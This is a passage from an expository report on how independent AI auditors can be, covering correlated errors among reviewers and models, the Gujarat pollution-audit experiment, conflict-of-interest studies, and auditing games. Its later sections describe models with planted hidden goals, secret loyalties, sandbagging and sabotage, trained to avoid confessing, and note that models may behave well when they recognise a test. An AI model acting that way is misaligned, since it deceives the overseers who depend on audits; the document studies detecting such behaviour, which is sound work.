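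Studying only pairs of reviewers cannot distinguish hard cases from a shared defect, but the two have very different consequences for larger panels. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared the two explanations by fitting both to the same miss rate and the same correlation (0.4375 before rounding). The comparison answers a criticism from Taiko Toeda, who replicated their calculations.

| Number of reviewers | All miss, if misses are unrelated | All miss, if a shared component is to blame | All miss, if some faults are just harder |
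|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 4.94% | 4.94% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 4.65% | 3.20% |
| 9 | Practically zero | 4.64% | 0.94% |

So 4.6% is the highest floor that fits the data, and the true floor could be zero. If hard cases explain most of the correlation, adding reviewers helps a developer somewhat, but switching to another company's model helps less than the developer hoped. A floor above zero still seems likely, because a hidden instruction that fools every model in a family would fool every auditor who relied on that family.

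For some checks there is a way around the problem. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, considered a complicated safety system backed up by one so simple that engineers could plausibly claim it was perfect. A perfect backup never fails, so it does not matter which cases the main system finds hard. The remaining doubt is whether the backup really is perfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, describe the resulting limit:

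chance that both fail ≤ chance that the main system fails × chance that the backup is imperfect

If the main system misses 10% of faults and there is a 5% chance that the backup has any flaw, at most 0.5% of faults get past both. This is why an AI audit might use short, fixed programs. A program that checks whether a published test score matches the recorded answers could be close to perfect. Nobody can write such a program to decide whether a model is being deceptive, so the method works only for the parts of an audit that can be reduced to a definite rule.

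### An outside firm with the wrong tools

Ghanem and Al-Bander combine ties, tools and evidence in one numerical model. It is essentially DeAngelo's formula with an added condition that the fault must have left a trace the auditor can trust. Their grades from 0 to 3 for control of the auditor, shared technology and evidence each supply one part:

- The control grade sets the chance of reporting: 0 for self-review, 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm that the auditee pays, and 1 for an auditor whom a third party appoints and pays.
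- The technology grade sets the chance of catching a fault that the auditee missed. It is 9.9% for the auditee's own model and tools, 29.0% for a different version with some shared tools, 50.9% for another company's model and tools, and 85.9% for auditors who share no learned component with the auditee.
- The evidence grade decides whether a fault is visible at all. An auditor who relies on ordinary provider logs, for example, cannot see that an operator has rewritten them.

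The example is an AI agent that matches a company's invoices to its orders. The table compares an outside firm that uses the same model family as the auditee with an internal team that uses different technology. Both have records that expose later tampering.

| Fault that the auditee missed | Outside firm, same model family | Internal team, different technology |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden instruction makes the agent suppress a warning | 8.9% | 51.6% |
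| A duplicate invoice names a different payee | 8.9% | 60.0% |
| An operator rewrites the log | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| The auditee's and auditor's AI agents secretly coordinate | 8.9% | 51.6% |
| Average | 29.2% | 55.8% |

The outside firm would report 90% of the faults it found and the internal team only 60%, but the internal team finds far more, while the outside firm finds only a tenth of the faults of most kinds. In the worst case for each, the internal team finds and reports 51.6% of the missed faults, compared with 8.9% for the outside firm. The outside firm does better only on the rewritten log, because the tamper-evident records expose the change automatically and the result depends only on willingness to report it.

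This result is striking for regulators who define independence by ownership and fees, but it depends on numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose, and some of those numbers affect it more than others. The assumed reporting rates could be badly wrong without changing the ranking, because the internal team would have to suppress about 90% of its findings before the outside firm performed as well.

The assumptions about technology are less certain. The internal team's 51.6% depends on a beta factor of 5%, the top of the engineers' range. When Ghanem and Al-Bander instead used 46%, the beta factor implied by the AI judges for faults that a fixed rule can't settle, the figure fell to 30.6%. The outside firm's 8.9% depends on the assumption that 90% of misses have a common cause when auditor and auditee use the same model family. If the true share were about 65%, the outside firm's figure would also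 be about 30.6%.

The model also leaves out what human auditors notice without AI. A person at the outside firm who reads a few hundred invoices might spot the duplicate, so 8.9% is not an estimate for a real audit firm. The model doesn't count false alarms either, so an auditor who flagged every invoice would score very well.

### Whether the weakest grade should decide

Ghanem and Al-Bander rate an audit by its lowest grade, which gives the outside firm 0 and the internal team 1. That order is right on their numbers, but the rule fails in other cases. An outside firm with a grade of 2 on everything surfaces 45.8% of missed faults in the worst case, less than the internal team's 51.6%, but gets a higher overall grade.

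A grade of 1 for control doesn't measure the same thing as a grade of 1 for technology. Suppose an internal team uses another company's model and has the best evidence, so it gets 1 for control, 2 for technology and 3 for evidence. Control has the lowest grade, but the team reports 60% of its findings and catches only 50.9% of the faults, so technology is the bigger weakness. Splitting one of the grades in two would also change some audits' overall scores without changing anything about the audits.

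DeAngelo's definition suggests multiplying instead. An auditor who catches half the faults and reports 60% of those reports 30% of all faults, which is lower than either rate, and improving either rate raises that share. Ghanem and Al-Bander compared scoring rules across all 64 combinations of grades and found that multiplying overstated an audit's worst-case performance in 16% of them, taking the lowest grade in 27%, and averaging in 92%. They keep the lowest grade partly because readers can see from it where the weakness is. It works reasonably well as a warning but is a poor way to choose between two auditors.

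Better scores would require measurements. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose planting known faults in AI agents and having auditors of each technology grade look for them. This would help estimate how many misses have a common cause for each type of fault. Each panel would need at least three auditors with the same technology, because results from pairs cannot distinguish a shared defect from a hard case.

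## Experiments on human auditors and reviewers

Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed that an outside firm paid by the auditee reports 90% of the faults it finds. Nobody has measured that rate for AI auditors. Economists measured something similar for pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, then changed who chose, paid and checked them. Other researchers have tested how having a client affects accountants' judgement, and how many errors reviewers find when they have no client.

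### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

From 1996, heavily polluting factories in Gujarat had to send the state's pollution regulator an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, the system had several protections used in financial auditing. The regulator certified auditors and could decertify them for false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row.

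*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an audit system that everyone involved thought was unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the samples they reported.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly placed about half of them under a reformed system with four changes:

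- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, which the researchers called back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

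The other plants went on hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the researchers back-checked a sample of these plants too, without warning the auditors.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, while back-checkers found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of their readings in a narrow band just under the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checkers' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The reform cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

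These figures allow a rough comparison with the assumed 90%. At plants that hired their own auditors, about 44% of back-check readings were over the limit, but only about 16% of the auditors' readings were. If auditors never reported a clean plant as dirty, they disclosed about 35% of violations. The same calculation gives about 86% under the reform. Both disclosure rates combine DeAngelo's two factors, the chance of finding a fault and the chance of reporting it, because an auditor who never took a sample failed to find the violation rather than to report it.

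In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once. They reported more pollution at plants where the researchers had assigned them than at plants under the old system, so the reform did not work simply by attracting better auditors.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured emissions at the plants. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reform, mostly because of cleaner waste water. This estimate is less secure than the one for false reports, since it falls to 0.11 if the most extreme 1% of readings are capped. The dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The regulator's use of penalties probably explains this. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in over 70% of cases when pollution was more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when it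 was less than one and a half times the limit. An honest audit of an AI developer might likewise change little if the developer expects no serious penalty.

### Which change did the work

The experiment cannot show whether the new source of pay made auditors more honest, because every plant in the reformed group got all the reforms together. Duflo and colleagues had too few plants to test each reform separately, and they doubted that some would work alone. A central fund does little if plants can still pick a lenient auditor, and an auditor whom nobody checks can keep a higher fee without doing more work.

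Two findings hint at the effects of the reform's separate parts. Reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. After back-checkers visited plants that hired their own auditors, those plants' auditors reported more accurately at plants of this kind, presumably because they realised they might be checked there too. Neither comparison was randomised, so something else could have caused the changes.

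The experiment is therefore limited evidence for ending the client-pays model. A regulator that added surprise checks without changing how auditors are paid might get much of the benefit, or very little. The experiment also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors, which would recreate the original problem among the back-checkers.

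### Accountants with an imagined client

Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, studied a kind of error less deliberate than inventing a reading. They gave 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five short accounting problems, chosen because the rules did not settle the answer. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor, and the rest read that they worked for an outside investor considering putting money into the company.

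Auditors who imagined working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for the investor. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 4% of the time. No money was at stake and there was no real client, so a real client relationship might have a larger effect.

The participants had recently come from Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, after its conviction for obstructing justice, and they had just signed a consent form titled "Auditor independence and bias". Both probably made them more cautious than usual. The study shows that the imagined client changed the auditors' judgements, but it cannot show which group judged better because the problems had no correct answer.

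Two further experiments asked members of the public to value a company, with a valuation by a panel of experts, $14 million, as the reference answer. In each, 112 people worked in groups of four, made up of a buyer, a seller and an agent for each. After advising their side, the agents privately gave the experimenter their own valuation and earned a bonus if it was close to the experts'. In the first of these experiments, sellers' agents valued the company at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The buyers' agents thought their role had lowered their figure by about $0.1 million, but their average was $4.2 million below the experts' valuation.

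How the agents were paid made no clear difference to these private valuations. Agents on a fixed fee were biased too, although they gained nothing from favouring their side. In the other experiment, getting to know the client made no clear difference either. Each experiment had only 56 agents spread over six conditions, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Still, the results suggest that the Illinois ban on tying an auditor's pay to the result would leave some bias in place, because an auditor on a fixed fee still knows which side hired her.

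In testimony to the SEC, published as *The Challenge of Auditor Independence*, Bazerman argued that because this bias is unconscious, attempts to deter people from it are "doomed to failure". Auditors in Gujarat did become much more accurate once someone checked their work and paid them for accuracy, but their work was different from financial auditing. A pollution auditor can become more honest by taking the sample and writing down the number. An accountant deciding how to treat an ambiguous contract may sincerely believe the answer that suits the client, so a penalty for dishonesty gives her no reason to change it.

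### When disclosure makes advice worse

Lawmakers often require people to disclose conflicts of interest, as Illinois does for AI auditors. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) argued that disclosure can make biased advice more biased. Cain's doctoral dissertation, which has the same title, details their experiment.

The participants were 147 students, who worked as advisers or estimators. An estimator saw a jar of coins for about ten seconds from three feet away and earned more for guessing its value accurately. An adviser examined the jar closely beforehand and sent the estimator a suggested value. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed too high. In one group, a note in large type under the suggestion disclosed that the adviser would profit from a high guess. The six jars were worth $18.16 on average.

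| Average per round | Adviser paid for accuracy | Adviser paid for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser paid for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |

Disclosure led the conflicted advisers to raise their suggestions by another $4. The estimators did discount the advice more, but by less than $2.50, so they ended up with larger errors. (Their average guess was almost exactly right under disclosure, but individual guesses were widely scattered.)

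Cain and colleagues suggest that advisers may exaggerate more because they expect the estimator to discount what they say, and because they feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

The coin task was flawed because people tended to underestimate the value of the jars, so inflated advice sometimes made their estimates more accurate. Cain describes a second experiment in which 261 people estimated the sale prices of four houses, keeping the same partner throughout. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those with a disclosed conflict $255,000. Disclosure therefore affected advisers similarly in a more realistic task.

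Researchers dispute whether the same would happen among professionals. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that laboratory results are mixed, with some experiments finding less harm when advisers face feedback, sanctions or professional norms. They think many of these favourable experiments are unrealistic because it is too obvious that the adviser is lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a coin-jar experiment in which advisers had reputations to protect. They also warn that compulsory disclosure can make matters worse, and say it may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients.

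Decision Science News' *Honesty, No longer the best policy?* records that the 2005 authors did not claim that disclosure always hurts the people who receive advice. A regulator could still use a published list of an AI auditor's conflicts to disqualify the auditor, but the list would help an ordinary reader much less. If an audit report says that the auditor gets 60% of its income from the developer, the reader cannot work out how much more favorable this made the verdict.

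### Reviewers and planted errors

Scientific reviewers are free of most of these pressures. Researchers have tested how many errors reviewers catch by putting known errors into papers and sending the papers out for review.

In 1998, Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *British Medical Journal* (*BMJ*) had already accepted, and sent it to reviewers. Those who responded mentioned two of the weaknesses on average. Neither hiding the authors' names from reviewers nor asking reviewers to sign their reports made a detectable difference to that number.

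Schroter and colleagues ran a larger version in 2008, using three papers about medical trials. According to *Keep calm and carry on*, a critique of peer review, they put nine major and five minor errors into each paper, and between 418 and 522 *BMJ* reviewers assessed each one. On average, the reviewers found 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, missing about 70%. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* gives a total of 607 reviewers and also reports that they found few of the errors.

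The result may understate reviewers' ability to find errors. A reviewer who finds a fatal flaw early has good reason to recommend rejection and stop looking. Editors also use several reviewers. If three reviewers each find 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, together they miss 34% (0.7³), or about three of the nine. But some errors are harder to spot than others, so their misses are probably related, which would raise the share they miss together.

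Genuine faults are no easier to find than planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in accounts of real medical trials.

*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials with 616 participants and found that training reviewers did not improve their reports, though the trials varied too much to rule out a modest benefit. The training was brief, for example a workshop, a self-study package or a talk with a senior colleague. A full-time AI evaluator with months to examine a model should do better than an unpaid reviewer with an afternoon, but nobody can say how much better without a similar test.

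### Seeing the author's name

Reviewers with no financial stake can still favour well-known people. In *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) had four people review each paper submitted to a computer science conference, but let only two of them see the authors' names. Reviewers who saw the names were more likely to recommend papers by famous authors or from leading universities and companies.

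Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) found a larger effect in *Nobel and novice*. They sent reviewers the same finance paper, co-written by a Nobel laureate and a little-known junior researcher. Of the reviewers who saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% of those who saw no name and 65% of those who saw only the junior author's name. The experiment used only one paper, and few authors are Nobel laureates.

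Hiding names seems to make reviewers fairer to unknown authors, but the *BMJ* trial suggests that it does not help them find errors. AI auditors will usually know which developer they are auditing, so most of an audit can't be blind. An audit firm could still blind parts of it, for example by removing the names from transcripts of several developers' models and mixing the transcripts together before staff grade them.

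### Two committees for the same paper

NeurIPS has twice tested whether a second group of reviewers would reach the same decision as the first. In 2014, the organisers sent about 10% of submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed on 43 (26%) of the 166 papers that completed the process. Each committee accepted only about half of the papers the other accepted.

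The organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale in 2021, without telling reviewers that a second committee was reading the same paper. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the two committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. If the committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, they would have disagreed on 35%. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

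Some of this disagreement was harmless. Committee leaders later answered questions about 99 of the disputed papers, and in 48% of their answers they called the paper borderline. In other cases, experts disagreed about the value of a contribution. But sometimes one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed. On 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions, so agreement within one group of reviewers did not guarantee that another group would reach the same decision.

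Some authors also answered only the committee that seemed more favourable, which may have increased the disagreement slightly.

The committees agreed even less about ethical concerns. One flagged 23 papers for ethics review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. Random flags would have overlapped on less than one paper on average, so agreement was better than chance but still low. NeurIPS reviewers were unsure what deserved a flag, and AI auditors without an agreed definition of an unacceptable risk might disagree just as much.

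Cortes and Lawrence estimate that about half the variation in the 2014 scores, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, came from opinions that other reviewers did not share. They also warn against treating consistency as the goal. For example, two committees that chose papers by counting their references would always agree, but they would choose papers for a bad reason.

### Pollution readings and AI safety claims

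A reform like Gujarat's could make AI auditors report more of what they find. The *BMJ* trials suggest it would not be enough, because reviewers with nothing to gain from leniency still missed most major errors. How much of the reform would work for AI depends on which claim the auditor is checking.

Pollution readings have a true value, so a second team in Gujarat could check them by measuring the same chemicals at the same chimney, typically about ten days later. Some claims about AI models can be checked similarly. If a developer says that its model refused 98% of 1,000 dangerous requests, another team can send the same requests to the same version of the model. A regulator could have a random fifth of such results repeated without warning, and pay auditors partly according to how closely their figures match the repeated results.

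Broader claims are harder to check. Gujarat had a fixed limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre of smoke, but AI auditors have hardly any agreed limits to apply. An auditor deciding whether a safeguard is adequate is more like the accountants with ambiguous contracts, or a NeurIPS committee judging papers. A regulator can't pay for accuracy where nobody knows the right answer, and paying auditors for agreeing with one another would reward shared mistakes.

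Rare failures are also hard for auditors to detect. A factory that pollutes heavily does so on many days of the year, so an auditor who visits has a good chance of catching it. A model that gives dangerous help once in 10,000 attempts would pass a test of 1,000 attempts about 90% of the time. A second auditor who repeated the test would usually find no failure either, even if both auditors were honest and careful.

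Factories knew when they would be audited and could run their filters harder on those days, which is one reason the back-checks were unannounced. Unannounced tests are less useful for an AI model that can recognise a test from its content, because the model could behave well whenever it was tested.

The Gujarat back-checkers also used the same equipment and procedures as the auditors. This helped catch invented readings, since differences in equipment could not explain a gap between the two figures. But if the standard method had undercounted a pollutant, the auditor and the back-checker would have agreed on the wrong number. An AI auditor who uses a judge model runs the same risk, and repeating the audit with the same judge would not reveal the error, regardless of who paid for the second audit.

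## Experiments on checkers that share methods with what they check

Software engineers found in the 1980s that checkers who build their own tools can still make the same mistakes. AI models from different companies often make the same mistakes too.

### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Multi-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the majority output wins, works best if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether they do. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all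 27 on a million more and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed on 1,255 of the tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected from their individual failure rates if failures were unrelated. Eight programs failed on two of those tests.

About half of the faults occurred in more than one program. The shared ones involved students from both universities, so one teacher's bad habits can't explain them. In one case, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and handled only one of the two angles. The most experienced programmer made several of the same mistakes as others.

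Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of the problem were harder than others. Another possibility was that ordinary testing had removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones.

A second program was still well worth having. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one program failed, another chosen at random failed on the same test only about 1.8% of the time, though this is far above the average failure rate of 0.07%.

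The experiment used short programs for a single task, written mostly by people with little professional experience. Supporters of multi-version programming attacked it. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the researchers accused some of them of misdescribing the work. Multi-version programming has recently returned because AI has made programs so cheap to write, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). But if one model writes all the versions, they share an author as well as a specification.

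### Wrong answers in common

Ghanem and Al-Bander argue that AI auditing is in a worse position than those programs, because systems built on the same model share components from the start. Auditing with another company's model should help, but models from different companies also make many of the same mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions on two public leaderboards. One covered 71 models and about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the other leaderboard, which had 349 models and usually more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

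Some wrong options are more tempting than others, so even two strangers would agree more often than random guessers. The gap from chance therefore overstates what the models have in common. But tempting options don't easily explain why a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no announced connection between them. An auditor who used both models for diversity would have got nearly the same opinion from each.

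Having the same developer was a poor predictor of how similar two models were. On the 71-model leaderboard, it raised agreement on wrong answers by only about two percentage points, whereas agreement was over 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that better models make more similar mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers started from a measure that corrects for this:

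similarity = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models each answer 90% of questions correctly and their mistakes are unrelated, both will be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would be expected to agree on 82%. If they are instead both right or both wrong on 91%, their similarity is 0.5, which is the agreement above the expected level (0.09) divided by the most it could be above that level (0.18). Goel and colleagues refined the measure to count two different wrong answers as disagreement and to account for the probability a model gives each option.

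Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, and question difficulty explained little of this trend. This complicates AI auditing because the models most capable of auditing a frontier model may also make the mistakes most like its own. All 130 models are now nearly two years old or older. Newer models could have diverged, but experiments with somewhat newer ones show little sign of it.

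### How much a panel adds

For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli had nine models from seven developers judge whether the second sentence in a pair followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 human annotators as the right answer.

On 1,000 items, the panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single judge was right 71.8% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

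The averages imply that when one judge was wrong, another chosen at random was also wrong about 59% of the time. For the students' programs, the figure was 1.8%. The judges had a harder task, and each got about a third of the items wrong, but a second judge was still much less useful than a second program.

Kohli also tried to separate shared faults from hard cases by using disagreement among the human annotators as a measure of difficulty. Difficulty explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall, or 13.5% with a finer scale. This suggests that the models share faults but does not prove it, because a sentence that is easy for people may be hard for language models in general. The answer key is also doubtful where the annotators disagreed.

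Changing the wording of the instructions barely affected the correlation between judges' errors, but asking the judges to reason step by step raised it from 0.39 to 0.46.

The result was similar on three other sets of items, where the nine judges were equivalent to between 2.0 and 2.5 independent ones. In all of these tasks, the judges chose from a short list of answers, which auditors do not have in a real audit.

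Correlations were even higher in forecasting, which is less like an exam. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a usual range for human forecasters that it gives as 0.1 to 0.3. The two ranges are only roughly comparable, because the human range comes from earlier research and an event that surprises everyone raises the correlation between all forecasters.

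### Judges that favour related models

Shared mistakes can distort grades as well as hide faults. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. This judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right when it had made the same mistake. The effect was stronger for models from the judge's own developer. The judge also underrated models stronger than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong on questions it had itself got wrong. An auditor who uses an older model to grade a new frontier model might therefore underestimate its abilities, which is dangerous if the test is about weapons.

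Goel and colleagues had nine judge models grade written answers from 39 models without an answer key. One judge, a large Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of a large Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). Every judge gave higher grades to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy (the correlations were between 0.35 and 0.65). This does not prove that similarity caused the higher grades, because nobody can yet make a model less similar to its judge without also changing its abilities.

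Some apparent favouritism is accurate grading. If a strong model prefers answers from its own family, those answers may be better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found that one common measure of family preference almost entirely measured quality, with a correlation of 0.95 between the two. They instead compared how different judges treated the same family's answers. If other judges choose a Llama answer 50% of the time and a Llama judge chooses it 56% of the time, the preference is six percentage points.

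Across 9,312 judgments by four families of open models, judges favored answers from their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Judges tended to prefer text that they would have been likely to generate themselves, which may explain much of the effect. The order of the answers mattered far more, and swapping the two answers changed the verdict 55% of the time. An auditor who uses such judges should address the order effect before the family preference.

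An AI reviewer might similarly favour a scientific paper that a related model had written. A difference of a few points would matter most for borderline papers. But Awuni and colleagues' judges chose between pairs of answers, whereas a reviewer usually scores one long paper at a time, so their figures are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in peer review.

### Searching for a planted flaw

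In an auditing game, one team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, and another team or an AI agent tries to find it. The first team knows what the flaw is, so it can score the attempt. This task is much closer to an audit than grading sentences is.

In the best-known game, which Marks and colleagues published in 2025, the model had a hidden goal of exploiting the system that scored it during training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams found this goal.

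People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, but AI agents can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes an agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internal activity. The agent solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Both figures may overstate the agent's ability, because the researchers had also used this game while developing it.

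Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, with 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Further training taught the models not to confess. The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since surpassed. It made ten guesses at the end of each attempt, and the attempt counted as a success if any guess was right.

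| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| A helper model that wrote many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A helper model that prompted the target to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplied the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
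| A tool that altered the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

More evidence sometimes made the agent perform worse. When it had Petri's reports to read, it asked fewer questions of its own and missed behaviours it would otherwise have found. The honesty tool led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent then investigated those faults.

Every model in this test had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a normal model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor and an ordinary Llama model with nothing planted. Under two sets of instructions to the Llama model, the auditor correctly concluded that nothing was hidden 49% and 53% of the time. It rarely did so when the instructions forbade the Llama model to deny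 having a goal. Most of the false alarms described vague, harmless-sounding goals that would fit almost any model. A developer could reasonably ignore reports from an auditor that raises so many false alarms, and might then ignore real faults as well.

### With and without inside access

Auditors often ask developers for access to a model's internals, but the evidence that this access helps them find more is mixed. In the *AuditBench* experiment, five tools that used internal activity raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on one of the easier groups of models. On the models most strongly trained against confessing, the same tools lowered the rate by between three and four percentage points.

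One planted behaviour was hostility to AI regulation. On one model, the agent found it in one of 16 attempts with chat alone. A tool that picked out concepts in the model's internal activity raised the count to eight, because it showed the agent that the model was processing ideas about regulation. But helper models that only wrote prompts raised the count to 15.

Access to training data may be more useful. Anthropic found that searching the data and using tools to read internal activity were both key to solving the Marks game. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) found that outside tests missed a narrow planted loyalty unless the auditor knew whom it served, while checks of the training data revealed suspicious examples.

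An auditor can also learn about a model by training it further. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested this on models that sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on tests than they could. One team prepared two such models and three harmless ones. The auditors spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining internal activity. They classified only one of the five models correctly, fewer than expected from tossing a coin. They missed one sandbagging model and wrongly judged all three harmless ones to be sandbagging.

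The other team had given the models strange but harmless habits, such as overusing double negatives, and these habits confused both the auditors and the tools that read the models' internal activity. The tools did correctly indicate that one model was sandbagging.

The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. Training on a single correct worked example made the sandbagging models perform at full strength. But it sometimes improved the harmless models too, so the auditors still classified only two of the five correctly. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers use such training to remove possible sandbagging, even if they can't tell whether it was there. Outside auditors could do this only if the developer let them change a copy of the model, which most requests for access don't include.

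The game had only one team of auditors and five models in its final round, so the scores are not reliable estimates of how often such methods work. But they show that capable auditors with inside access can do very badly.

### Auditing the developer's own models

Anthropic uses its own automated auditor to examine new Claude models before release. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of that process in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two harmless versions. The automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. A researcher who had not been told which models were saboteurs then had two hours to identify them.

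The automated auditor's overall reports and scores exposed only one of the three. The researcher identified all three and did not accuse either harmless model.

The automated auditor almost always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts, but the system lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of transcripts, many of which contained other odd behaviour. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A model from another company could lose evidence in the same way, so changing vendors might not have helped.

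The test was fairly easy, because the saboteurs sometimes acted openly and hadn't been trained to hide their sabotage. The experiment is good evidence for having a person read the raw transcripts. But the researcher works for Anthropic and plays a similar role in its real audits, so the experiment doesn't show whether an outsider would do better or worse.

An earlier Anthropic agent drew out seven of ten planted behaviours by holding many conversations with each model, but it too needed a person to read many transcripts afterwards to identify the real problems.

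Safety training can limit an auditor model too. *ANCHOR* (2026), which proposes a new auditing tool, argues that existing AI auditors either refuse to play a malicious user or fail to draw harmful behaviour out of the target model, which makes estimates of catastrophic risk too optimistic. If the auditor and the target learned to refuse similar requests, a test that finds no harmful behaviour might only show that the auditor never made a dangerous request.

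### Planted flaws and natural ones

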